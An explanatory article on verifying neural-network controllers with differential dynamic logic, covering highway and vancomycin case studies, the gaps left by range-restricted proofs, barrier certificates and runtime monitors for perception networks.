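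### Highway driving

The highway study by Prebet and colleagues used a written specification and the highway-env simulator, both supplied by the organisers of a case study challenge. The researchers trained two networks and found both unsafe.

The first network has two layers of 256 ReLU units, according to slides by Prebet and colleagues, and it did not crash in 1,000 simulated runs. The query for two cars took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions with counterexamples. With the simulator's standard traffic, simulations started from these regions led to 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. When the car in front made an emergency stop, they led to 3,593 crashes.

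The problem had not shown up in the simulator because its other cars follow a model developed for studying traffic jams, in which they rarely brake hard. The researchers then ran 1,000 tests in which the car in front always braked hard and the network-controlled car had only the minimum braking power that the specification guarantees. The network-controlled car crashed in 996 of them, although it could have avoided a collision from every starting state.

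Two safeguards based on the controller monitor reduced crashes to zero. The first replaces every rejected action with one from a fallback controller, and the second lets the network choose again among the permitted actions. In standard traffic, the first lowered the average reward from 17.63 to 16.72, while the second left it unchanged. With the braking car, both raised it from 5.44 to 16.47.

For the second network, the researchers changed the training so that 80% of the runs started inside the invariant and the other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 units and assumed that the brakes always deliver a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind braking cars.

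It still failed the query, which this time covered two to five cars and assumed that each additional car drives faster than the one behind it. Verification took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in standard traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars. Training with more frequent emergencies had therefore removed the crashes from the tests without making the network safe.

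### Where specification and simulator disagree

In 181 of the simulations with standard traffic and 40 of those with braking cars, the controlled car crashed even when it braked fully. According to the proof in dL, this cannot happen. The crashes occurred because the simulator moves the cars in short steps instead of continuously.

Suppose the simulator works in steps of a tenth of a second, and in each step moves a car at its old speed before lowering the speed. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared should stop after 40 metres, but in the simulation it needs 41. A car ahead that brakes at the same rate from 10 metres per second stops after 10.5 metres instead of 10. The simulated gap therefore ends up half a metre too short, which would cause a collision if the original gap was only just sufficient. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error shrinks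 to five centimetres. Prebet and colleagues found that such crashes disappeared with finer steps, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

They found several other differences between the two descriptions.

| Feature | Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" action | slows the car unless it is already standing | lowers a target speed, which can still leave the car accelerating |
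| Braking power | may vary between a minimum and a maximum | always the maximum |
| Car in front | may brake fully at any time | rarely brakes hard |
| Starting states | all states from which braking prevents a crash | apparently a small part of them |
| Speed | between 0 and V | occasionally outside this interval |

The first difference would have made the proof meaningless for the networks that came with the case study. If a car drives at 10 metres per second and its target speed is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, so the car still speeds up. The researchers therefore changed the simulator's settings and trained new networks whose actions match the specification.

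The last difference is a mismatch of value ranges. The network receives the car's speed divided by 2V, and the query bounds this number between 0 and 1. The inputs can therefore represent speeds of up to 2V, twice the maximum in the specification. A speed slightly above V is within the network's input range but outside the invariant, so the proof does not cover it.

Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and attributed every discrepancy to the simulator, though they acknowledge that this is not always justified. Without a written specification, it can be unclear whether the model or the simulator describes the real car better, and a network trained in one may fail a query derived from the other.

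### Vancomycin dosing

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood becomes too high. *Vancomycert* describes a network that chooses a dose every 12 hours and a proof that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses follow. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. The query covers patients within these ranges:

| Input | Range |
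|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kilograms |
| Body temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Drug concentration | 0 to the safe limit |

The dose has a lower bound of zero but no fixed upper bound. The safety condition itself limits it. After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. If the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays below the limit, and the next dose comes no earlier than the peak, the same reasoning applies again at every later dose. With *c* for the current concentration and *L* for the limit, the condition simplifies to

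```
dose  ≤  V · (L − c) · exp(kₑ·t)      where  t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)
```

Here V is the volume in which the drug spreads, kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates it, and t is the time until the peak. For a given patient, everything on the right except c is constant, so the largest safe dose falls linearly to zero as the concentration approaches the limit. A linear verifier can check this because it involves none of the curved conditions that made the cruise control query difficult. The proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, handles the exponential functions and the induction over doses.

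As in cruise control, the difficulty arises at the limit, where the network has to give no drug at all. The researchers had added a small positive offset to the network's output for technical reasons, so they split the query. Up to 99% of the limit, the network has to satisfy the condition above. Beyond that, its dose has to stay below a small threshold, and the study treats any dose below the threshold as zero.

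A patient who recovers may leave the verified ranges for temperature and white blood cell count, because many healthy adults have a temperature slightly below 36.5 °C or fewer than 7,500 white blood cells per microlitre. The study does not discuss this problem. The simulation that produced the training data avoided it by clipping both values to fixed limits.

Other limits come from the plant model. It treats the body as a single volume and assumes that the patient swallows the drug, although doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. The rates and the volume enter the query as fixed numbers, so each patient needs a separate check, and the result is only as reliable as these numbers. The formal total counts only the doses that the controller has given, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the first dose.

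The training data came from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed a simple rule. The study achieves its purpose of showing that a network can meet a specification against overdose, but it does not evaluate how well the network treats patients. Meeting the specification is no evidence that this network would help a patient, because a network that never gave any drug would also avoid an overdose.

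### Common findings

The Zeppelin network and both highway networks had completed their simulated tests without a crash before the queries revealed unsafe commands. Each network's tests rarely or never included the situations in which it failed, and more tests of the same kind would probably have missed them too.

Counterexamples were most useful when they were used directly in further training. Many of the cruise control network's new training runs started in regions where it had failed, and after two rounds almost nothing was left to correct. The second highway network was trained on more emergencies, but its runs did not start from the first network's counterexamples, and it still failed in thousands of regions. Two cases aren't conclusive, especially since the highway networks have many more inputs, but they suggest that computing the counterexamples is worth the hours it takes.

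The networks are small by current standards. Those with reported sizes have between 32 and 512 ReLU units in their hidden layers. Running time depends on more than size. The highway network with 32 units took 1.9 hours because the query involved up to five cars, while the cruise control network with 256 units and two inputs took less than two minutes.

One contract was enough for all the cruise control networks, and another for all eight aircraft networks. Teuber and colleagues think the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

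## What a range-restricted proof leaves out

The cruise control proof gives a range-restricted guarantee, which covers only runs whose values pass the range check. If the car starts in a permitted state, and the gap, the closing speed and the acceleration are within their intervals at the end of every pass through the loop, the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip lasts. But the proof does not show that the values will stay within their intervals, and the guarantee no longer applies once a value fails the check, even if the network's own commands caused the failure.

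### A verified network that crashes

A very small network is enough to show the consequences. It computes one weighted sum and clips it to the interval from −100 to 100:

```
g(p, c)  =  clip(25p + 3.75c − 3175)
```

This network passes the cruise control query. At gaps of up to 100 metres, the loop invariant limits the closing speed to about 141.4, so the sum is at most 2,500 + 530 − 3,175 = −145 in every state the query covers, and the network brakes fully. The controller monitor always accepts full braking, so the restricted contract holds for this network.

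Now let the car start 78.5 metres behind the other, at the same speed, and let the network decide every tenth of a second.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 0 | the network brakes fully and the car falls back |
| 0.7 | 103 | −70 | the gap fails the range check, and the model discards the run |
| 1.2 | 150.5 | −120 | the network switches to full acceleration |
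| 2.4 | 222.5 | 0 | the gap reaches its maximum |
| 3.9 | 110 | 150 | a crash is now unavoidable |
| 4.0 | 94.5 | 160 | all values are back in range, and the network brakes fully |
| 4.8 | 0 | 82 | the cars collide |

The car starts at the maximum gap of 222.5 metres and accelerates at 100 m/s² for 1.5 seconds. Its closing speed rises to 150 m/s and the gap shrinks by 112.5 metres, to 110. Stopping from that speed takes 112.5 metres, more than the car has left. It keeps accelerating and re-enters the range at a gap of 100 metres with a closing speed of about 156.5 m/s, above the invariant's limit of 141.4 m/s there.

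The controller monitor would have rejected the network's command at 3.8 seconds, when the gap was 124.5 metres and the closing speed was 140. Full braking at that moment would have left 26.5 metres to spare. The query did not include this state because the gap was above 100 metres.

The restricted contract remains valid throughout because the model discards the run at 0.7 seconds. A range check only at 4.0 seconds would succeed, but the proof requires success after every pass from the start. The guarantee can restart if the car returns in a state that satisfies the invariant, because in this model the invariant is also the condition that starting states must meet. For a car that accelerates at 100 all the way back, this happens only if the maximum gap was below 200 metres.

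For this network, the guarantee for unlimited time covers very little driving. The network always brakes fully within the range, so the gap eventually grows past 100 metres, whatever the starting state. The longest run that passes the check starts at a gap of 100 metres with a closing speed just under 141.4 metres per second. The car almost touches the one in front after 1.41 seconds, and the gap is back to 100 metres after 2.83 seconds.

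### When no run passes the check

If no run can pass the range check, every safety claim about the program is vacuously true, because a box formula holds whenever its program has no runs.

If a typing error set the lower bound of the gap to 100 and the upper bound to 0, no state would satisfy R, so the restricted contract would have no permitted starting states. A theorem prover would then accept both a proof that the cars never collide and a proof that they always do.

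An engineer can rule out this extreme case by asking a solver for a state that satisfies both the starting condition and R. A stronger test is to prove that some run survives a whole pass. This needs care, because the loop may run zero times and the differential equation may run for zero seconds, so a run in which nothing moves would count as a survivor. The engineer should therefore require the motion to last the full control period:

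```
φ ∧ R  →  ⟨ctrl; plant; ?(R)⟩ (t = T)
```

This formula is false for the cruise controller. When the gap is 99.9 metres and growing at 100 metres per second, every permitted acceleration takes the car out of range within a tenth of a second, so the guarantee ends before the next regular decision.

### When the surviving runs are too easy

A contract can guarantee almost nothing even when many runs survive the check. Suppose an engineer limits a velocity variable to between 0 and 200, thinking that positive values mean the gap is shrinking, when in the model they mean it is growing. The check then discards every run that ends a pass with the car closing in. Acceleration is constant during a pass, so a car that is not closing in at the start or end of a pass is not closing in during it either. The gap therefore never shrinks in a surviving run, and the contract holds even for a controller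 that always accelerates. Many of that controller's runs survive, because a car falling back at 50 metres per second can accelerate at 100 metres per second squared for half a second before the check discards the run.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for an automated car that has to stop before an obstacle. In its model, ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, and a safety controller overrides that request when necessary. The paper describes two ways that reasonable-looking assumptions let KeYmaera X prove a faulty safety controller safe.

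In one model, the assumptions made the car safe whatever the safety controller did. Obstacles appeared only where the car could still stop, and the driving software never requested an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one period. Proving that at least one good run exists did not expose this error, because the model did have good runs.

Removing the controller exposes this kind of error. If every pass through the loop still preserves the invariant, the proof provides no evidence about the controller. For cruise control, the test replaces the envelope with an arbitrary acceleration between −100 and 100. The contract still holds with the mistaken velocity bounds, which reveals the error. It fails with the published ranges, as it should, because a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 60 metres per second can accelerate into it without leaving the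 range first.

The other error is closer to what happens with the small network. The controller checked only whether the car would reach the obstacle within the next period, and ignored the distance needed to stop afterwards. In an example from Selvaraj and colleagues, the car starts at rest one metre before an obstacle, and the controller lets it accelerate at 1.8 m/s² for one second. The car is then 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. At the braking rate of 3 m/s² that the model assumes for obstacles, it needs 0.54 metres to stop.

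This should have been a counterexample. But at the start of the next pass, the model again assumes that the obstacle is far enough away for the car to stop, so it discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it was and keeps only those in which the obstacle has moved at least 0.44 metres further away. The assumption was meant to exclude obstacles that appear too late for any controller to stop the car, but it also excluded the consequences of the controller's own mistake.

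Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this error by adding a condition on the invariant. In its simplest form, the condition requires every state that satisfies the invariant to also satisfy the assumption about obstacles. They proved in KeYmaera X that a general version of it rules out the error. With the condition added, the faulty controller no longer had a proof, but a corrected controller, which also reserves room to brake after accelerating, still did.

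The analogous condition for a range check is that every pass from a state in I ∧ R also ends in R. The small network violates it at a gap of 96.5 metres and a closing speed of −60, where full braking takes the gap to 103 metres. Establishing this condition, or detecting its failure during operation, turns the range assumption into a guarantee.

### Signs in specifications and recorded data

Vacuous proofs are a familiar problem in hardware design. For example, a circuit that never produces a request satisfies the requirement that it acknowledge every request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always point to a real problem. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), checking for vacuous passes has since become standard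 in commercial model checkers, which automatically compare a design with its specification.

Engineers can apply the same idea to recorded drives. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a recording as satisfying a formula vacuously if it still satisfies the formula after one of the formula's elementary conditions is replaced by "false". For example, an engineer can replace "the gap is positive" with "false" in the claim "whenever the values are in range, the gap is positive". The altered claim is true of a recording only if the values were never in range during that drive.

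For drives that do enter the range, how long they stay there is a more useful measure than the share of reachable states the range contains. In the unrestricted model the gap can grow forever, so a range that ends at 100 metres contains a vanishing share of those states. If the gap first exceeds 100 metres four minutes into an hour-long drive, the guarantee covers the first four minutes and any later stretch that begins in a state satisfying both I and R. It does not cover the rest, even if the gap was below 100 metres for most of the hour.

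The engineer can also move the bounds slightly and repeat the query. If the upper bound on the gap rises from 100 to 102 metres, the small network fails. At a gap of 102 metres and the highest closing speeds that the invariant allows, it brakes at only about 89, while the monitor requires almost 100. The proof for the original range therefore gives no reason to expect safe behaviour outside it.

### Four claims about one network

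A safety claim can limit the time, the values, both or neither. All four versions have a definite answer for the small network. The car may start in any state that satisfies the invariant. If the claim limits the values, the starting state must also satisfy the range formula.

| | Values within R | All real values |
|---|---|---|
| No collision for half a second | true | true |
| No collision for unlimited time | true | false |

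The claim in the upper right is true because, within the invariant, the network brakes fully whenever the gap is 101.6 metres or less. Even under full acceleration, the car needs at least 0.59 seconds to close a larger gap. The claim in the lower right is false because of the collision after 4.8 seconds.

A proof for unlimited time and all values would imply the other three claims. The two claims that limit only time or only values each imply the claim that limits both. A proof for half a second over all values does not cover the next half second, and a proof for unlimited time within R does not cover a gap of 103 metres. The small network satisfies both of these claims and still crashes, so proving both does not prove the strongest claim.

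A time limit of half a second also excludes part of every long trip, but a value limit may exclude none of it. The closing speed never exceeds its published bound of 200, while the gap exceeds its bound of 100 metres whenever the car falls far enough behind.

### Arguments for bounded claims

One argument for bounded claims is that many limits are real, such as the limit on a car's relative velocity that Teuber and colleagues mention. If a real car can never exceed a limit, checking for that limit discards none of its runs, and the bounded claim is as good as the unbounded one. But this has to be argued separately for each variable. A real limit is plausible for speed and acceleration but not for the gap between the cars, because full braking, the safest command in the model, widens it.

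Bounds also keep irrelevant counterexamples, such as the one at a distance of a thousand kilometres, from invalidating a useful result. But the 100-metre bound on the gap also excludes the state at 124.5 metres where the small network makes its fatal decision. The need to exclude irrelevant counterexamples therefore supports some bound, but not one as low as 100 metres.

Safety proofs need assumptions, and it is reasonable to exclude states in which every controller would fail. Selvaraj and colleagues note, for example, that no controller can guarantee safety if obstacles may appear directly in front of a moving car. This reason does not apply to a gap of 103 metres that is still growing, because braking works there and the car has more room than it had inside the range.

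### Arguments against them

The main objection is that people need protection most when conditions are unusual. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) discuss this problem in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, which concerns software that builds a controller automatically from a specification. They imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false and the specification no longer requires anything. The system may then stop serving all planes, even though it could have ignored the extra one or responded a little more slowly.

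A sensibly trained network will probably still behave reasonably outside the proof's bounds, at 103 metres for example, but the evidence for that has to come from tests. If the network behaves badly there, another mechanism can take over, which would need its own safety argument.

The objection is stronger when the system itself can make the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player shortly before the end. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a toy forklift stopped in some situations and did not move again, which the researchers traced to assumptions in the specification that the controller could force to be false. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires assumptions that the system cannot falsify by its own actions.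 The bound on the gap fails this requirement because the car can leave the range by braking.

The danger does not depend on anything having searched for a loophole. Synthesis software tends to find such loopholes because it searches for any behaviour that satisfies the formula, whereas reinforcement learning rewards driving performance, and a network gains nothing by leaving the range. The small network still left it by braking, which looks like caution.

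The restricted contract still covers every pass before the one that leaves the range, so it rules out the crudest loophole, crashing first and breaking the assumption later. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar rule in one widely used form of synthesis, where a system must keep its safety guarantees at least until a safety assumption fails.

They also describe stricter standards for what happens afterwards. One, called k-resilience, requires a system to still meet its guarantees after up to k violations of its assumptions, provided it has enough time to recover before the next ones. Another tolerates small failures of the guarantee only after small failures of the assumption. Such a standard would not be hard to meet for a cruise controller that drifts slightly out of range. Full braking keeps the car inside the invariant at 103 metres as it does at 100, so the network would only have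 to keep braking when the closing speed requires it.

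## Turning the range assumption into a guarantee

A guarantee that assumes certain value ranges no longer holds once a value leaves its range. An engineer can prove that the values always stay within their ranges, or have a simpler controller take over if one doesn't. If an assumption is hard to prove in advance, a runtime monitor can check it and raise an alarm when it is violated.

### Proving that the network stays in range

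No network can guarantee that every pass from a state in I ∧ R ends in R. For example, the car is in both I and R when the gap is 99 metres and growing at 50 metres per second. Even at full acceleration, the gap then reaches 103.5 metres by the next decision and 111.5 metres before it starts to shrink.

The proof therefore needs a smaller region, containing only states from which the car can still stop falling back in time. Let r = −c be the speed at which the gap grows. As with the braking distance, the gap grows by another r²/(2A) under full acceleration before r reaches zero. A car that is falling back must therefore satisfy p + r²/(2A) ≤ 100. At a gap of 80 metres, r can be at most √4,000, or about 63.2 metres per second. Call the region K:

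```
K  ≡  I ∧ R ∧ (c ≥ 0  ∨  p + c²/(2A) ≤ 100)
```

K contains about 85% of the states in I ∧ R. In all the others, the car is falling back too fast.

Staying below 100 metres is the collision problem in mirror image. Let q = 100 − p be the room that is left. Then q' = −r and r' = −a, which are the original equations with acceleration in the place of braking. The quantity 2Aq − r² stays constant under full acceleration, just as D stays constant under full braking, and the conditions E₀ and E₁ have counterparts for the upper limit. An engineer can add these to the control envelope and prove a contract that has no range check:

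```
K  →  [(ctrl_K; plant)*] (p > 0 ∧ R)
```

The two sets of conditions do not conflict for these constants, because the upper limit requires acceleration only at gaps of roughly 50 metres or more, where the original envelope allows it.

For this contract, the verifier checks whether any input in K leads the network to an output that the new controller monitor rejects. K is bounded, so the verifier still gets the finite intervals it needs, but the bounds now come from an invariant that the network preserves. If the verifier finds no counterexample, a car that starts in K never collides or leaves the range.

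The new monitor also accounts for the time between decisions. At 80 metres and 63.2 metres per second, the car is still in K, but only immediate full acceleration keeps it there. The network may brake fully for one more period only if

```
p + rT + BT²/2 + (r + BT)²/(2A)  ≤  100
```

At a gap of 80 metres, this limits r to about 44.8 metres per second. The small network that crashed in the earlier example fails the new query. At a gap of 80 metres and r = 60, it brakes fully. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 86.5 metres and the car needs another 24.5 metres to stop falling back.

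The stronger result requires more of the network, which must brake almost fully near the lower edge of K and accelerate almost fully near the upper edge. A designer can relax the upper requirement by calculating the region with a weaker acceleration, such as 80 instead of 100. At 80 metres, r can then be at most 56.6, but any command between 80 and 100 keeps the car inside the region when it is on the upper edge.

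This approach works only for variables that the controller can influence strongly enough. In the cruise control model, the car ahead drives at constant speed. If it accelerated away instead, no controller could keep the gap below 100 metres. In the vancomycin study, no choice of dose guarantees that a recovering patient's temperature stays above 36.5 °C.

When a controller fails the check, engineers can retrain it or repair it directly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method called ReachECO for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one command to each. ReachECO computes the reachable states forward in time. If the current command leads to a forbidden state, it looks for a better one. If none exists, it goes back to earlier steps, since a car may already be going too fast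 for braking to help. It changes the commands only in the cells it selects. If the reachable states for the next step all lie within those for the current step, the result holds for unlimited time.

Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers for three tasks, including adaptive cruise control. An engineer could use the same search to keep a controller in range by declaring every gap above 100 metres a forbidden state.

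### Certificates on a bounded domain

The region K follows from a simple calculation of stopping distances. For more complicated dynamics, researchers often train a neural network to describe such a region. In a common form of barrier certificate, a function h is negative at every forbidden state, and the certified region consists of the states where h is zero or positive. One condition that keeps the system inside is

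```
h' + h  ≥  0     wherever h ≥ 0
```

Here h' is the rate of change of h along the motion. The condition lets h fall, but no faster than exponential decay, so h never drops below zero.

A Lyapunov function can serve the same purpose. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) compares it to stored energy that is lowest at a target state and decreases along every motion nearby. A system that starts below a given energy level therefore stays below it.

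Both methods need care on a bounded domain, because a verifier checks the conditions only there. Suppose a cruise controller aims for a gap of 50 metres and reacts continuously with the command a = (p − 50) − c. A suitable energy function is

```
V   =  (p − 50)² + c²
V'  =  −2(p − 50)c + 2c((p − 50) − c)  =  −2c²
```

The states with V < 2,500 form a disc that just fits between gaps of 0 and 100. V never increases, so a car that starts in the disc stays there. It therefore neither collides nor leaves the range, and the controller never commands more than about 71.

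If the car starts at a gap of 100 metres, falling back at 50 metres per second, it leaves the range at once, even though V is 5,000 and decreasing, as the condition requires. The set of states with V ≤ 5,000 extends beyond the range, so the car can leave the range without leaving the set. A certificate therefore proves that a system stays in the domain only if the whole certified region lies inside the domain. This requirement can exclude many usable states. The disc is about half the size of K, and at a gap of 80 metres it excludes any state where the car is falling back at 40 metres per second or more.

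In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verify both parts. Their method checks that h is negative everywhere in the domain outside a given safe set, and that the condition on h's rate of change holds wherever h is zero or positive inside that set.

The second check is harder because the rate of change depends on the slope of h as well as its value. By the chain rule, the slope of a network is a product of one matrix per layer. The method bounds each product of two varying quantities by linear expressions. If x is at least x₀ and y at least y₀, then (x − x₀)(y − y₀) cannot be negative, so

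```
xy  ≥  x₀·y + y₀·x − x₀·y₀
```

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. The method bounds the dynamics in a similar way, replacing them with a tangent plus an allowance for the error. It divides the domain into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and compares the linear bounds on each. If the result for a triangle is inconclusive, the method splits that triangle at its longest edge and tries again.

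Vertovec and colleagues verified six certificates completely on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. For comparison, they gave four of the same networks to dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers.

| Units per layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | no result in time |
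| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | no result in time |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

In the cases where both methods finished, the new one was more than 300 times faster. The time needed depends at least as much on the system under study as on the size of the network, since certificates with two layers of 64 units took from under two seconds to 36 minutes.

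A control barrier function shows that in each state of a region, some permitted command keeps the system inside it. It doesn't show that a particular network controller issues such a command. Guaranteeing that the system stays inside the region also requires a check of the controller, or a filter that corrects its commands during operation.

### Moving the range check into the controller

The range check in the plant model discards runs, but a check in the controller can decide what the car does next. Let ĝ be the network including its clipping layer. The controller uses the network inside the range and brakes fully outside it:

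```
if R then a := ĝ(p, c) else a := −B
```

The test reads only the gap and the closing speed, since clipping already keeps the command within its bounds. With this controller, the original contract holds without any range check in the plant model. The proof uses a more general form of the VerSAILLE theorem, which Teuber and colleagues prove for any controller that a suitable formula can describe. The formula may be any condition on states and new commands that allows at least one command in every state. Here it is

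```
κ  ≡  (R ∧ a⁺ = ĝ(p, c))  ∨  (¬R ∧ a⁺ = −B)
```

According to the theorem, the controller inherits the original contract if I ∧ κ → M is true for all values, where M is the controller monitor. There are two cases:

```
I ∧ R ∧ a⁺ = ĝ(p, c)  →  M
I ∧ ¬R ∧ a⁺ = −B      →  M
```

The upper line is true if the clipped network has passed its query. The lower line is true because the monitor accepts full braking in every state. The original contract therefore covers the combined controller for unlimited time and for all real values. It also covers motion in which the gap briefly leaves the range between two decisions.

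The network has to be safe only on a bounded set of inputs. The unbounded part of the proof concerns only the fallback controller and is simple algebra. If no single command is always permitted, the fallback can choose its command based on the state, as long as the monitor accepts that choice at every state in I ∧ ¬R.

The argument requires the car to clip the network's output exactly as the verified version does. It also requires the controller to detect correctly whether the state is in range. If a faulty radar shows 50 metres when the true gap is 150, the network stays in control in a state that the query did not cover.

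The fallback keeps the controller safe but makes it less useful. Once the small network from the earlier example has left the range, the fallback brakes fully at every later decision, so the gap never shrinks again and the network never regains control. This prevents a collision with the car ahead, but a real car would stop in its lane, and the contract does not cover traffic behind it.

A better fallback brings the car back. For gaps above 100 metres, it could use these rules:

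```
c ≤ 10:   a := 50
c > 10:   a := 0 if E₀ holds, otherwise a := −B
```

The monitor accepts all of these commands. In the example, the gap peaks at 152 metres, and the car then approaches at 15 metres per second. It returns to the range about five seconds after leaving it, and at that speed it needs little more than a metre to stop closing the gap. Then the small network brakes again, and the cycle repeats. The fallback keeps the car safe but doesn't correct the network's poor driving.

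The same construction covers regions within the range where the network failed its query. After retraining, the cruise control network still had one such region, at gaps of up to eight centimetres, and Teuber and colleagues propose emergency braking there. Adding the region to the condition for braking completes the proof and sacrifices nothing, since full braking is almost always reasonable that close to another car.

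Engineers could go further and check every command with the controller monitor, and have the car brake whenever the monitor rejects one. Prebet and colleagues tested safeguards of this kind in their highway study. The cruise controller's original contract would then hold for any network, verified or not, and for all values. But nobody would know in advance how often the car would brake unexpectedly. A network that passes its query never triggers the safeguard within the range.

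### Hidden values as a runtime assumption

A range check on the gap takes two comparisons. For a network that receives camera images, the useful intervals are often those for the values of a hidden layer, as described earlier. Suppose such a network must never command an acceleration above 3 metres per second squared, and that it computes its command from two hidden values:

```
a  =  0.2·y₁ − 0.3·y₂ − 1
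```

In the training images, y₁ ranged from 0 to 20 and y₂ from 0 to 10. The largest command for any point in this box is 0.2·20 − 0 − 1 = 3, so the command stays within the limit for every image whose hidden values lie in the box. The network already computes these values, so a runtime monitor only has to compare them with their bounds.

If an image produces y₁ = 45 and y₂ = 0, the command is 8, and the monitor rightly raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm at y₁ = 25 and y₂ = 10, although the command is a harmless 1. In a third image, the early layers fail to detect a pedestrian, but both hidden values are normal and the command is 2, so the monitor raises no alarm. The proof still holds, because it covers only the step from hidden values to command.

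A monitor usually cannot determine what is really in front of the camera, so Cheng and colleagues list indirect ways to detect perception errors. A system can compare the camera with another sensor, check the result against physical laws, or look for objects that vanish from one image to the next. Monitoring the hidden values supplements these methods.

### False alarms and misses

Bounds that are too narrow cause frequent false alarms. One method that Cheng and colleagues describe accepts a hidden unit's value if it lies within three standard deviations of its mean. A normally distributed value does so about 99.7% of the time. But if the monitor watches 64 independent units, all of them are within their bounds for only about 84% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise more than one false alarm every second on average.

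A box that spans the smallest and largest training values does much better. If the N training images and the next image are independent samples from the same source, the chance that the next image gives a particular unit a new minimum or maximum is at most 2/(N + 1). For 64 units and 60,000 images, the chance of any alarm is at most 0.21% per image. That could still mean an alarm every 47 seconds on average, which is far too often if each one triggers full braking.

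Wider bounds reduce the monitor's false alarms, but the proof must hold for the same bounds, which limits how wide they can be. If the engineer raises the limit for y₁ from 20 to 25, the largest command rises to 4 and the proof fails.

Most monitors for unusual inputs have no such link to a proof. They compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that adjusts and compares 19 of these monitors. One example goal in the paper is to detect as many blurry images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. A monitor that meets this goal could still raise false alarms on up to 30% of ordinary images, which is too many for a car that treats every alarm as an emergency.

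Azeem and colleagues compare monitors without fixing a threshold by measuring the probability that a monitor gives an unusual image a more suspicious score than an ordinary one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On a network for handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm had the best result for images with random noise, 0.89, but got 0.00 for images with inverted colours. Another monitor, MDS, got 1.00 for inverted colours but only 0.62 for noise. No monitor exceeded 0.64 for images with increased contrast.

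A monitor that performs well on one kind of unusual input may fail completely on another. These tests used image classifiers, so results for controllers may differ. The box monitor is missing from the comparison because it has no single threshold to vary.

### Alarms that come in time

An alarm makes a system safer only if a safe response is still possible. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) cites the Simplex architecture as an established example. In Simplex, a verified backup controller can override the main one, but the backup needs enough time and room to work.

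Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a perception system that processes ten images a second and stops detecting an object. The car keeps going until the monitor detects the error, and by then full braking may not stop it in time. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, plus 2 metres for every image that passes before the alarm. If the obstacle is 31 metres away when the error begins, the monitor has three images in which to detect the error. Designers can suppress false alarms by waiting for three suspicious images in a row, but here that would use up nearly all the spare distance.

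An alarm at 100 metres is too late to keep the gap in range, but an earlier one can work. Before each decision, a guard could check whether the car would still be in K after one more period of full braking. If not, the guard would override the network with full acceleration. With the small network, the car starts at a gap of 78.5 metres and brakes. After 0.4 seconds, the gap is 86.5 metres and growing at 40 metres per second. Another period of braking would make a gap of 103.5 metres unavoidable, so the guard overrides the network. Within about a second, the gap settles into a cycle between 98.5 and 99.5 metres.

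With this guard, any clipped network that passes the restricted query stays in K for as long as it runs. The ride would be very uncomfortable, because the small network and the guard keep alternating between full braking and full acceleration.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Henzinger and colleagues also look ahead, in their case to check certificates that nobody has fully verified. Checking a certificate over a large state space may take hours, but a single run visits only a tiny part of that space. Their monitor therefore checks the certificate only at states the system could reach in the near future. It computes these states from the current state, the plant model and the known limits on the commands, so it does not need access to the controller.

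Suppose the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and has to guarantee the next h seconds. Because the check takes time, a result based on the current state arrives up to ε seconds later, and it must remain valid until the next result, another ε seconds after that. Each check therefore has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict from such a check guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold for the next h seconds. A warning comes early enough if h is at least as long as the fallback controller needs.

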